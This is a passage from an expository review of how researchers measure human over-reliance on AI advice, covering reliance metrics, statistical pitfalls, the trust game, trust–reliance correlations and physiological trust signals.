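By this scoring, A over-relies in 14 of 20 cases, or 70%. But in 8 of those 14, A had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI offered it. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, consider this the main problem with the traditional view, because without a first answer researchers can't tell whether a person relied on the AI or would have given the same answer anyway.

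The same terms can also refer to different calculations. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by the number of all initial disagreements. By this definition, A's over-reliance is 6 ÷ 34, or 18%, instead of 70%. Readers can't compare two published rates of over-reliance without checking the denominator of each.

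The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores only cases in which exactly one party starts out right. It has two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first

RSR = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where only the person was right at first

The dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues, uses ratios of odds to measure how strongly the technology pulls people towards good or bad decisions. Its measure of automation bias is the odds that a person gives up a right answer for wrong advice, divided by the odds that the person keeps it, with both odds calculated over all cases. For A, this is (6 ÷ 94) ÷ (6 ÷ 94), or 1, meaning that A gave up right answers for wrong advice as often as A kept them. For B, the formula divides by zero, because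 B never kept a right answer against the AI. The labels are also confusing, since a switch from a wrong answer to a right one counts as "beneficial over-reliance".

RAIR and RSR are probably the best default for yes-or-no tasks because they are easy to explain and leave out agreement that would have occurred anyway. Tasks with more than two options need extra care because a participant and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree. This could happen in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), where participants chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue. Someone who switches from one wrong diagnosis to another raises the switch fraction but affects neither RAIR nor RSR.

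### Two reviewers with the same accuracy

The measures give very different pictures of A and B:

| Measure | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Switch fraction | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Over-reliance (traditional) | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Under-reliance (traditional) | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| RAIR | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| RSR | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Reviewer A, who exercises some judgement, and reviewer B, who merely forwards the AI's answers, can have the same final accuracy. But A catches 6 of the AI's mistakes and B catches none, which matters to an organisation that pays for human review to catch them.

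RAIR and RSR have to be read together. Someone who switches at random in 65% of disagreements should average a RAIR of 0.65 and an RSR of 0.35, which add up to 1. B's scores also add up to 1, but A's add up to 1.23 because A switched more often when the AI was right (73%) than when it was wrong (50%). If a new design raises RAIR and lowers RSR by the same amount, people have become more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling its good advice from its bad advice.

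*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that assessed both photographs and specifications. Some participants could see whether the two assessments agreed. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that its advice was right. When participants saw agreement, they followed the advice more but did not get better at overriding its mistakes. If the researchers had measured only how often people followed correct advice, showing agreement would have seemed helpful.

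*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to be cautious about concluding that A relies on the AI more appropriately than B. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the person and the AI disagree, and compares it with that of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. It then divides the person's lost performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

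How we judge A and B depends on what can be seen in the X-rays. Suppose first that a perfect reader could always tell which party was right. That reader would switch in exactly the 22 cases where only the AI was right and reach 92% accuracy. A and B both fell 12 points short of that. A also switched 22 times, so A's reliance level was ideal and the whole shortfall is discrimination loss. B switched 34 times, and B's shortfall is all reliance loss.

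Now suppose the X-rays contain no clue about which party is right in a disagreement. The AI is right in 22 of the 34 disagreements, so the best policy is to follow it every time, as B does. B's RSR of 0 would then result from a sensible policy. Real tasks fall somewhere in between, and a researcher who calls a low RSR "inappropriate" should have some evidence that people could have spotted the AI's mistakes.

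Guo and colleagues also object that right-or-wrong scoring treats all errors alike. A reviewer who rejects advice with a 51% chance of being right makes a much smaller mistake than one who rejects advice with a 95% chance, but each counts as one case of under-reliance.

### Too few AI mistakes

A's RSR of 0.50 is based on only 12 cases. Its 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from about 0.25 to 0.75, so A may keep anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of right answers when the AI is wrong. A's RAIR is based on 22 cases, and its interval is narrower but still wide, from 0.52 to 0.87.

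To narrow the interval for RSR to about 10 points on either side, a researcher would need nearly 100 cases in which the AI is wrong and the reviewer starts out right. If 12 of every 100 cases are of this kind, the task needs about 800 cases, far more than most people will do in one sitting. More accurate systems make the problem worse because they make fewer mistakes. The same calculation applies when an employer puts known mistakes among real cases.

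In the study by He and colleagues, each batch had six questions, and the AI was wrong on two of them. One person's RSR for a batch could therefore only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it was undefined for anyone whose initial answers to those two questions were both wrong. The standard deviations were 0.43 to 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a score between 0 and 1. Such scores can show a difference between large groups but give almost no information about one person.

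One result in that study is hard to interpret. People who had overestimated their own performance averaged 0.27 on both RAIR and RSR. Taken literally, this means they usually ignored the AI when it was right and usually gave in when it was wrong. That would be strange behaviour, and another possibility is that people with no cases to score received a zero, which would lower both averages. Researchers should always report how many people had an empty denominator and how they scored them.

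Pooling many reviewers helps, but 600 answers from 50 reviewers with 12 relevant cases each are less informative than 600 independent answers, because they all concern the same few mistakes and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Making the AI wrong more often also provides more data, but people who notice the extra mistakes may rely on it less, and the study would then measure how people treat a worse system than the one in use.

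The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), over-reliance averaged 0% among people who saw the explanations that made the AI's errors most obvious. An RSR measured with obvious mistakes doesn't measure how people handle subtle ones, so the test cases should include the kinds of mistake that the real system makes.

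### How the first answer changes the second

The two-step task needs a first answer as a baseline, but giving that answer can change what people do next. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 240 trainee teachers in China. One group chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, saw an AI recommendation and then chose again. A second group saw the recommendation before choosing anything, and a third had no AI. Six of the 12 AI recommendations matched the judgement of an expert panel, and the other six were misleading.

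When the recommendation was misleading, the group that answered first had 1.9 times the odds of a fully correct final answer and 60% lower odds of copying the recommendation completely. When the recommendation was good, the answer-first group did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.82, 95% interval 0.60 to 1.13). The data are therefore compatible with answering first having no effect on how well people use good recommendations, or making it fairly substantially worse.

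*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports a similar effect for judgements of guilt in criminal cases. People who judged a defendant before seeing an incorrect AI assessment were more accurate than people who judged after seeing it, even though the assessment was no longer on screen when the second group judged.

If employees will see the AI's advice immediately, as they do in most software, a two-step experiment, in which participants answer before seeing the advice, will probably underestimate how often employees copy the AI's mistakes. A researcher can check by randomly assigning some participants to see the advice straight away. The researcher can't tell which of their answers came from the AI, but can compare their average with that of people who had no AI. Suppose 20% of people choose a particular wrong answer with no AI, and 50% choose it when the AI recommends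 it from the start. The advice has then raised the rate by 30 percentage points in the planned workflow. The two-step group is still useful for showing which individuals switched.

A gap between the two steps, such as the two-week break in the pathology experiment, might weaken the influence of the first answer. But people asked the same question twice also change their answers for no particular reason, and some of those changes will happen to match the AI's answer. A group that answers twice without seeing advice, like Yan's third group, shows how many changes to expect by chance.

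Cases where the AI agrees with the reviewer's first answer can also be informative, although RAIR and RSR exclude them. If both give the same wrong answer, the reviewer's confidence may rise from 4 to 6 out of 7 while the answer stays the same. In a hospital, that reviewer might then skip a second opinion. Collecting confidence ratings before and after the advice reveals this effect and adds only a few seconds per case.

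### Following advice without trusting it

Participants can follow advice for reasons other than trust, like the doctor who ordered a sepsis treatment because she had no time to check. Rosbach and colleagues imposed a time limit on half of the tumour-cell estimates, and the AI's predictions influenced the experts' final answers more on those estimates. Under the time limit, experts did not abandon right answers for wrong advice more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. Rosbach and colleagues also cite research in which time pressure had the opposite effect.

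Reliance also depends on people's opinion of their own ability. In the study by He and colleagues, participants who overestimated their own performance switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who judged their performance accurately. The overconfident participants may have thought no worse of the AI than the others did. A low switch fraction is therefore weak evidence of distrust unless the researcher has also asked people how good they think they are at the task.

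The most direct way to find out why people switch to the AI's answer is to vary the suspected cause. If researchers randomly give some participants 15 seconds per case and others unlimited time, the difference in switching shows how much is due to haste. They can also vary the AI's accuracy and let participants experience it. Switching is at least consistent with trust based on performance if it rises with accuracy, but not if it changes only with the time limit.

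### Continuous tasks

Pilots and drivers don't answer a series of separate questions. They decide from moment to moment whether to leave part of the work to a machine, so researchers need measures based on the timing of their actions. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, list five:

| Measure | What the operator does |
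|---|---|
| Delegation | Hands over a task that the operator could do manually |
| Compliance | Follows a recommendation or prompt from the system |
| Intervention | Overrides the system or takes manual control |
| Reliance | Leaves the system in charge without trying to override it |
| Response time | Takes a certain time to act after a prompt or alert |

Their experiment recorded three of these. Seventeen US Army aviators completed four simulator trials of about five minutes each, doing four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. Automation was available for all four tasks. Switching it on unprompted counted as delegation, switching it on after a prompt counted as compliance, and the total time it was on counted as reliance.

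The 17 aviators each completed four trials, so each task could be delegated 68 times. They delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24. Compliance with prompts did not vary by task but was more likely when aviators reported a heavier workload. Their stated trust predicted none of the three behaviours. A single score for "use of automation" would have combined delegation, which varied by task, with compliance, which varied with reported workload.

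The aviators' use of the automation did not differ significantly between 70% and 90% accuracy. Lee and See's term for this is poor resolution. The aviators may not have noticed the difference in accuracy during five-minute trials, or the study, with only 17 people, may have been too small to detect their reaction to it.

These measures also need information about whether the system was right, because people should intervene when the automation is about to fail and leave it on while it works well. Researchers can log faults and calculate separate intervention rates for faulty and normal periods. These rates are the continuous equivalents of how often people reject wrong and right advice.

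Compliance is also hard to compare between aviators in this simulator, because prompts appeared when performance fell below a threshold. Struggling aviators therefore had more chances to comply, and those who delegated early may have had fewer. The share of prompts an aviator complied with is a fairer measure than the number, although the prompts still arrived at different moments for different people.

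Response time is the hardest of the five to interpret, and on its own it is poor evidence of trust. An operator who acts two seconds after an alert may trust it or may already have seen the problem. One who takes ten seconds may be checking the alert or may be busy with something else. Gaze recordings can help to separate these explanations.

The same measures could describe how people use AI agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. For example, a programmer delegates by asking an agent to fix a bug, complies by approving its request to delete a file, and intervenes by stopping it halfway. If the log shows that she approved 200 requests at a median of one second each, she can't have read many of them, but a researcher couldn't tell from the log whether she trusted the agent or was tired of being asked.

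### Sending money to an AI

Economists measure trust between people with the trust game. Two players each start with some money. The first can send any part of their money to the second, and the experimenter triples that amount. The second player then decides how much to return. The sender gains if more than a third of the tripled amount comes back and loses if less does, so the amount sent measures the sender's willingness to be vulnerable.

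Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, had 400 US residents play one round online as the sender. Each player had 10 tokens, worth a penny each to the participant. A short text described the other player as a human or an AI agent and rated their skill in the game as 1 or 10 out of 10. It also called the other player a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for themselves. Samson and Zaleskiewicz treated "partner" as high warmth and "opponent" as low warmth.

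On average, participants sent 5.6 tokens to humans and 4.9 to AI agents. The whole difference came from the low-warmth descriptions. Participants sent 6.3 tokens to a well-meaning partner of either kind, but 4.9 to a self-interested human and 3.5 to a self-interested AI. Greater skill raised the amount sent by about 0.7 tokens, with a similar effect for humans and AI agents. The evidence for a gap between humans and AI is modest, with p-values of 0.04 for both the overall difference and its dependence on warmth.

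It isn't clear what sending money to an AI shows. A human recipient can want the tokens and feel obliged to return some, but an AI has no ordinary use for them, so participants had to guess how somebody had programmed it or who would end up with the money. Someone who sends 3 tokens to an AI may distrust it, dislike gambling or see no point in being generous to software. The warmth descriptions add another problem because they state the other player's motives outright. A participant who reads that an opponent wants what is best for itself has good reason to expect little back, whatever its manner.

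Samson and Zaleskiewicz reply that an AI can serve the same function as a human trustee. They follow Mayer and colleagues in defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and argue that people are increasingly vulnerable to AI systems because these systems affect their wellbeing. They point out that the game has predicted self-reported trust in earlier research, even after allowing for people's other social preferences. They concede that the game is highly stylised and does not always predict behaviour outside the laboratory, especially in more complex work with AI.

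This reply is fairly convincing about the sender, who really can lose money and has to form some expectation about the AI. But it doesn't show that generosity, risk attitudes and guesses about programming affect the amount sent to an AI in the same way as the amount sent to a person. It would help to add one condition where the recipient can't return anything, so any money sent is a gift, and another where a random device returns money with known odds, so sending is purely a gamble. Asking participants how much they expect to get back would also show whether they send less to an AI because they expect less from it.

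With such controls, the game could be a reasonable test of an AI agent that negotiates or spends money on someone's behalf, since the user's main worry is whose interests the agent serves. It is a poor test of a diagnostic tool, because a doctor's willingness to send ten pence to an AI has no clear connection with her ability to notice when the AI has misread a scan.

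## Checking whether stated trust predicts reliance

Researchers who have both a trust score and a record of what people did with the AI's advice can check whether stated trust predicts reliance. Many skip this check and use reliance as a measure of trust. Published correlations between the two range from slightly below zero to 0.95, but much of that spread arises because researchers calculate the correlation in different ways.

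### The average across people

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance, and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) gives detailed figures from what appears to be an earlier version of the review, which covers 25 correlations from ten papers. Each correlation is between scores on a trust questionnaire and how often people used an automated system or agreed with it.

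The average correlation between stated trust and reliance was 0.15, which means that trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance (0.15 squared). If we split a large group of users in half by trust and again by reliance, about 55% of the more trusting half would also be in the more reliant half, compared with 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated.

The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from an experiment with six people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97. Another experiment in the same paper, also with six people, produced −0.16. The average may be slightly too high, because one paper reported the value of a significant correlation but not of a non-significant one. All ten papers appeared between 1992 and 2022, so none covers the chatbots people use now.

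Patton also looked at experiments that varied the automation's accuracy, and found that average trust and average reliance consistently rose together. This can happen even when the correlation between trust and reliance across people is low. For example, better accuracy could raise everyone's trust by one point and everyone's use by ten percentage points, even if the people who trusted the system most were no more likely than others to use it.

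Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose about twice as fast as reliance when accuracy improved, though the exact ratio depends on how one compares points on a rating scale with percentages of use. If a company improves its AI and trust scores jump, how much users rely on it will probably change less.

### Seventeen Army aviators

Ranes and colleagues designed their simulator experiment partly to test whether trust predicts use. Before the trials, the 17 aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation (trait trust). After each of the four trials, they filled in the Jian scale, which measured their trust in the automation they had just used (state trust).

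Aviators with higher trait trust also reported higher state trust (p = 0.047), but neither score predicted what they did:

| Behaviour | p-value for trait trust | p-value for state trust |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation (switching automation on unprompted) | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Compliance (switching it on after a prompt) | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Reliance (total time it was on) | above 0.48 | above 0.48 |

Task type and reported workload were better predictors of reliance. Aviators rated their workload at 20.8 on average when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they ignored it. But the researchers controlled the order of easy and hard phases, and that order had no detectable effect on use. The link between workload and compliance could therefore partly reflect which aviators were struggling, rather than an effect of workload itself.

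Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between belief and behaviour, but with only 17 aviators, a high p-value is weak evidence that no link exists. If each aviator had contributed one trust score and one measure of use, and the observed correlation had been zero, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.48 to 0.48. That result would count against a correlation of 0.6 but would be compatible with Patton's average of 0.15, and even with 0.4. Testing each aviator four times adds some information, but Ranes and colleagues report no correlations or confidence intervals that would show how much. A study would need about 350 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15.

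The trust questionnaire was also less specific than the behaviour. Aviators gave one set of ratings per trial for automation that handled four different tasks. An aviator who trusted it to manage resources but not communications could only give a middling rating, which would not predict which task they would hand over. The analysis also used the total Jian scale score, which combines trust and distrust.

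The low stakes may have mattered too. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley propose that trust affects reliance only when an operator has a salient choice and faces some risk. The aviators had a choice, but a bad decision in the simulator could not hurt anyone.

### Trust during a sequence of decisions

The strongest correlations come from *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), in which participants worked through 30 two-step problems with a simulated AI. Two groups of 30 laypeople answered science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them, based on everything so far.

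Srinivasan and Thomason compared each trust rating with whether the same person switched to the AI's answer on the next problem, using only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The correlation was between 0.80 and 0.95 in the three groups. Patton's average of 0.15 is much lower, but it measures something different.

Srinivasan and Thomason pooled the decisions of everyone in a group, calculated the switch fraction at each trust rating, and correlated those fractions with the ratings. Averaging many decisions at each rating removes most of the noise. Suppose people switch in 30% of disagreements when their trust is 0, and this share rises by 4 percentage points with each point of trust, reaching 70% at a trust of 10. The switch fractions then lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. But if all eleven ratings are equally common, the correlation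 between trust and switching in single decisions is only about 0.25.

Pooling also mixes differences between people with changes within one person. A doctor who always reports a trust of 9 and usually switches raises the correlation without any change in trust. The results therefore don't show how much a person's reliance changes when their trust does.

The doctors' error rates are more useful. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures come from only 20 doctors, but the differences are large enough to matter in practice.

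In further experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether trust ratings could be used to tell when people needed help. The AI gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust rating was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when the rating was above 8. The supporting reasons reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13–31%, and the counterarguments reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10–23%. Giving the same explanations on every problem was generally less helpful. This is decent evidence of criterion validity, since the ratings could be used to identify when an intervention would improve decisions.

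The trust ratings would be hard to replace with usage records. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from data such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. In new sessions, their estimates correlated with the actual ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51. Software that adapts to users' trust would probably still have to ask users how much they trust the AI.

### One fact-checking study with two names for its score

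Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found a moderate correlation across people between stated trust and reliance. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims with an AI's verdict on whether each claim was true. They could open two pieces of evidence before choosing to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group also saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Afterwards, everyone filled in a ten-item trust scale. People with higher trust scores used the AI's verdicts more often (r = 0.425) and were less likely to say they had based their decisions on the evidence (r = −0.29).

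However, Warren and colleagues also report the correlation between trust and use of the verdicts within each of the three groups, and all three are negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). A correlation can be positive overall and negative within every group only if the groups differ greatly on both measures. These groups were nearly the same on both. Their average trust ranged from 32.0 to 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and they used between 52% and 58% of the verdicts. Differences that small could shift the overall correlation by only about 0.01, so the positive and negative figures can't all be right.

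The positive figure is probably correct. Warren and colleagues also report a regression coefficient of 0.91 with a standard error of 0.135, which implies a correlation of 0.425 in a sample of this size. The three negative values average −0.29, the same as the overall correlation between trust and use of the evidence, so they may be misplaced results from that analysis. This is a guess that only the original data could confirm. Failing to reverse the scale's two negatively worded items would not explain the conflict, because it would have affected both the overall and within-group figures.

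Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the first study, with the same participants, questions and correlations, including the negative ones. The main difference is that Sun calls the score "subjective reliance" instead of "subjective trust", reasoning that this is essentially what the scale measures. A reviewer who searched by topic could easily count one result twice, once as evidence about trust and once as evidence about self-reported reliance.

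The ten items measure two different things, so neither name fits all of them. Six measure perceived trustworthiness, meaning whether the person thinks the AI is competent, honest and well-intentioned. The other four measure willingness to depend on it, for example whether the person would feel comfortable acting on its information. Participants answered these four right after making eight decisions about whether to use the AI's verdicts, so some of the correlation may come from people describing what they had just done. Scoring the two sets separately would show whether beliefs about the AI also predict behaviour.

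The behavioural measure has a weakness too. Participants did not first answer on their own, so the measure may count cases where they would have given the same answer without the AI. For both reasons, 0.425 may overstate how well trust predicts reliance.

### How noise weakens a correlation

Random error in either measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the expected effect is:

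observed r = true r × √(measurement reliability of trust score × measurement reliability of reliance score)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.5, the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, and the reliance score has a reliability of only 0.4 because it comes from ten decisions. The observed correlation will then be about 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.3. A researcher would conclude that trust accounts for 9% of the variance in reliance, when the true figure is 25%.

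Reliabilities as low as 0.4 are quite plausible for behavioural scores, because people make few relevant decisions and each depends partly on the case. In this example, even a perfect questionnaire would raise the observed correlation only from 0.30 to 0.32. Collecting 40 decisions instead of ten would raise the reliability of the reliance score to about 0.73, and the observed correlation to about 0.40. The reliability estimate uses the formula for Cronbach's alpha, with each block of ten decisions treated as an item.

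Noise probably doesn't fully explain Patton's low average. With the reliabilities in the example, an observed correlation of 0.15 would imply a true correlation of 0.25. For noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.15, the reliability of the reliance scores would have to be only 0.1.

The corrected figure is also unsuitable for some purposes. It estimates how closely trust and reliance are related, but a hospital that wants to predict which doctors will follow bad advice has only noisy trust scores to work with.

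### Differences between people and changes within one person

Trust could strongly affect each person's reliance and still be a poor guide to who relies on an AI most. Suppose Maria's trust in an AI rises from 3 to 5 out of 10 over a week, and the share of disagreements in which she switches to its answer rises from 55% to 65%. Tom's trust rises from 6 to 8, and his switching rises from 25% to 35%. Both switch more when they trust the AI more, but Tom trusts it more than Maria does and switches much less, perhaps because he is more confident in his own judgement.

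Patton's own experiments support that explanation. Participants managed a warehouse or tried to detect hostile ships, and could choose whether to use automation. Their use of it was related to the difference between their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. Measuring self-confidence as well as trust may therefore improve predictions of reliance.

People also differ in how much they rely on AI for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students, who said they trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help because they feared embarrassment. The students doubted AI's accuracy but used it a lot because it was private and always available. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight interviews can't show how common this is, but among such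 students the heaviest AI users could easily be the most anxious rather than those who trust AI most.

How specific the trust question is probably matters too. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier research in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance, and the Army study found no link either. A rating of one AI on one kind of task, updated after each problem, should be a better predictor. But a question can be too specific. Responses to "Do you think this answer is right?" would probably predict acceptance very well, because saying yes is almost the same as saying you will accept the answer.

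### Running the check

A team that wants to know whether trust scores predict reliance among its own users should collect the scores before it measures reliance, because people may otherwise base their ratings on what they have just done. The team should also record enough decisions to get a reasonably stable reliance score for each person. To test this, it can calculate one score from each person's odd-numbered decisions and another from the even-numbered ones, and see how well the two agree.

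The team should then choose an analysis that fits its purpose. If it wants to choose which employees need training, it should compare people's average trust with their average reliance. If it wants software to warn people when their trust is unusually high for them, it should subtract each person's average from their ratings and test whether they rely on the AI more than usual when their trust is above that average. In both cases, it should analyse decisions where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong, because a trust score that predicts only how often people agree with the AI won't show who will miss its mistakes.

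## Reading trust from gaze, skin, heart and pupils

Asking people how much they trust an AI interrupts their work, and Srinivasan and Thomason found that usage records were a poor substitute for asking. Many researchers have therefore turned to bodily signals, which sensors can record continuously while someone drives, flies or reads. But researchers must first infer a person's state of mind, such as calm, from a physical measurement, such as how much their fingers sweat, and then infer trust from that state, and either inference can be wrong.

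### What the sensors record

| Signal | What the sensor records | What drives it | How researchers get from it to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Where the eyes point | What the person is attending to | People who trust a system check it less |
| Electrodermal activity (EDA) | How well the skin conducts electricity | Sweat glands, which become more active with arousal | Less sweat means calm, and calm means trust |
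| Heart rate and its variability | The timing of heartbeats | Nerves that speed up or slow down the heart, breathing, movement | A slower, more variable heartbeat means calm, and calm means trust |
| Pupil size | The diameter of the pupil | Light, mental effort, arousal | Unsettled: wide pupils could mean suspicion or interest |
| Skin temperature | The temperature of the skin's surface | Blood flow, the temperature of the room | Unsettled: researchers have read a rise both ways |

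Eye trackers divide gaze into fixations, when the eyes rest on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between spots. People can choose where to look, but they have almost no direct control over their skin, heart or pupil responses.

Two electrodes on the fingers or palm measure EDA. The signal has a slowly drifting level and brief rises that begin a second or more after an event. *Measuring Trust with Psychophysiological Signals* (2020), a review of research on trust in people and machines, calls this slowness the main limitation of EDA. By the time a person's reaction to one AI answer appears in the signal, the next answer may already be on the screen.

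Heartbeats can be timed with electrodes on the chest or, as in many watches, with a light that shines on the skin. A common measure of variability is the RMSSD:

RMSSD = √(average squared difference between successive heartbeat intervals)

If four intervals between heartbeats last 800, 850, 790 and 830 milliseconds, the successive differences are 50, 60 and 40, and the RMSSD is about 51 milliseconds. RMSSD tends to fall under stress and rise when people relax, but exercise and slow breathing also change it.

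### Gaze shows whether someone is checking

Gaze is the most direct of these measures of trust, because people check a system when they doubt it. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) pooled three experiments for NASA. People who trusted the automation's performance more looked less often at the task it was handling. Trust in how the automation worked, or in why it was built, had no such link with gaze. That makes sense, since people can find out whether a system is working by watching a gauge, but not what its makers wanted.

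*Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* (Walker, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in automated driving. Drivers who reported more trust in the car watched the road less and paid more attention to another task they had to do.

Gaze is a behaviour and, like reliance, can change for reasons other than trust. A nurse with three alarms going off will look at each monitor less, however much she trusts it. A driver in an automated car may watch the road because he likes the view rather than because he distrusts the car.

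The link between gaze and trust can also reverse direction. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, had 40 people in a laboratory read answers to health questions, each labelled as coming from a human professional or an AI. People who trusted the answers more looked at the label for longer. If the researchers had assumed that people look longer because they are checking an answer they distrust, they would have ranked these readers in the wrong order. Researchers therefore need to retest a gaze measure that works for one display before using it on another.

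For many purposes, researchers don't need to infer trust from gaze. If a radiologist accepts an AI's finding of "no fracture" without looking at the wrist image, the hospital has found a weakness in its safeguards, whether she trusted the tool or was in a hurry. But looking at the image doesn't show that the safeguards worked, because someone can look straight at an error and fail to notice it.

### Arousal has too many causes

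Electrodermal activity (EDA), heart rate and pupil size respond to arousal or effort, which have many causes besides distrust. Walker and colleagues found that drivers with more trust had lower EDA, and that gaze and EDA together predicted stated trust better than either did alone. But the more trusting drivers also spent less time watching the road and more time on a non-driving task. Watching traffic may be more arousing than that task, so their EDA could have been lower even if they felt no calmer about the car.

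Ranes and colleagues considered bodily signals for their study of Army aviators. An earlier review from their group had judged several such measures suitable for use in aviation, but the researchers left them out. All of the measures tracked physiological arousal, which the researchers considered a better fit for stress than for trust. An aviator's heart may race because he distrusts the automation, because he is flying low, or because he has just run to the aircraft.

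The health-information study shows how hard these signals are to interpret. Each of the 40 participants read 12 answers and rated each one on a 13-item trust questionnaire. No measure of heartbeat, skin conductance or skin temperature correlated significantly with trust. This is evidence against a strong link, but the test could easily have missed a weak one, because it compared the averages of 40 people and corrected strictly for the number of correlations.

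The signals did differ slightly between labels. Heartbeats were more variable when the label said "AI" (p = 0.025). This is usually taken as a sign of calm, and therefore of trust, but participants trusted those answers less (3.67 out of 5, compared with 3.80 for the human label). Sun and colleagues suggest that people put less thought and emotion into reading answers labelled as AI. This is plausible, and if so, more variable heartbeats can indicate indifference as well as trust.

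Skin temperature was also higher for answers labelled as AI (p = 0.029). Sun and colleagues first interpret the rise as a sign of more arousal or stress, and later in the same paper as a sign of less, so skin temperature can't provide evidence for either interpretation.

These differences may be due to chance. The researchers ran 18 tests on the bodily signals, and three had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one. They did not correct for the number of tests because most of the signals were unrelated to each other, but unrelated tests can each produce a false positive. A standard correction would have left none of the results significant.

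Light also strongly affects pupil size, so a pupil that widens when a chatbot's answer appears may be reacting to the answer or to a darker screen. Researchers can match the brightness of the screens and measure each person's pupils at rest first.

A better way to isolate trust is to vary it while keeping the task the same. For example, a researcher could tell half the participants that a system is right 95% of the time and the other half that it is right 60% of the time, then show everyone the same outputs. If electrodermal activity (EDA) differs between the groups, workload and lighting are unlikely explanations. But people who expect more errors may also work harder, so the researcher should measure effort too.

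### How a model learns to predict trust

Since each signal is ambiguous, researchers often use a statistical model to find the combination of many signals that best predicts trust. Some models, called classifiers, sort people or moments into categories, such as high and low trust, while others predict a score.

*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of the second kind. Participants supervised a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data and was right either 67% or 84% of the time. Every 45 seconds the task paused, and participants used a slider to rate their agreement with the statement "I trust this autonomous system". These ratings were the labels that the model was trained to predict.

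Between ratings, sensors recorded gaze, pupils, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. A cap recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) and changes in its blood oxygen. Researchers can also use EEG to look for the brain's response to a particular AI error, but this study used it as another input to the model.

The researchers removed noise from the recordings, cut them into 45-second pieces and summarised each piece as a list of numbers called features. A feature might be average pupil diameter or the strength of one brain rhythm at one electrode. They adjusted the bodily features for each person's baseline, because people differ in how much they sweat and how fast their hearts beat.

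Together with clicks and background surveys, this produced 680 features. The researchers reduced the number with LASSO, a regression method that penalises large coefficients, so that those of unhelpful features shrink to zero. They then fitted an ordinary regression to the remaining features, about 320 on average, and tested it on data they had held back.

One of the 680 candidate features was the participant's own report, after each trial, of how much they had relied on the system's recommendation. A model that uses this feature depends partly on self-report, which the sensors were meant to replace. Two trained staff also had to help fit the sensors at each session.

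### 2,304 observations from 12 people

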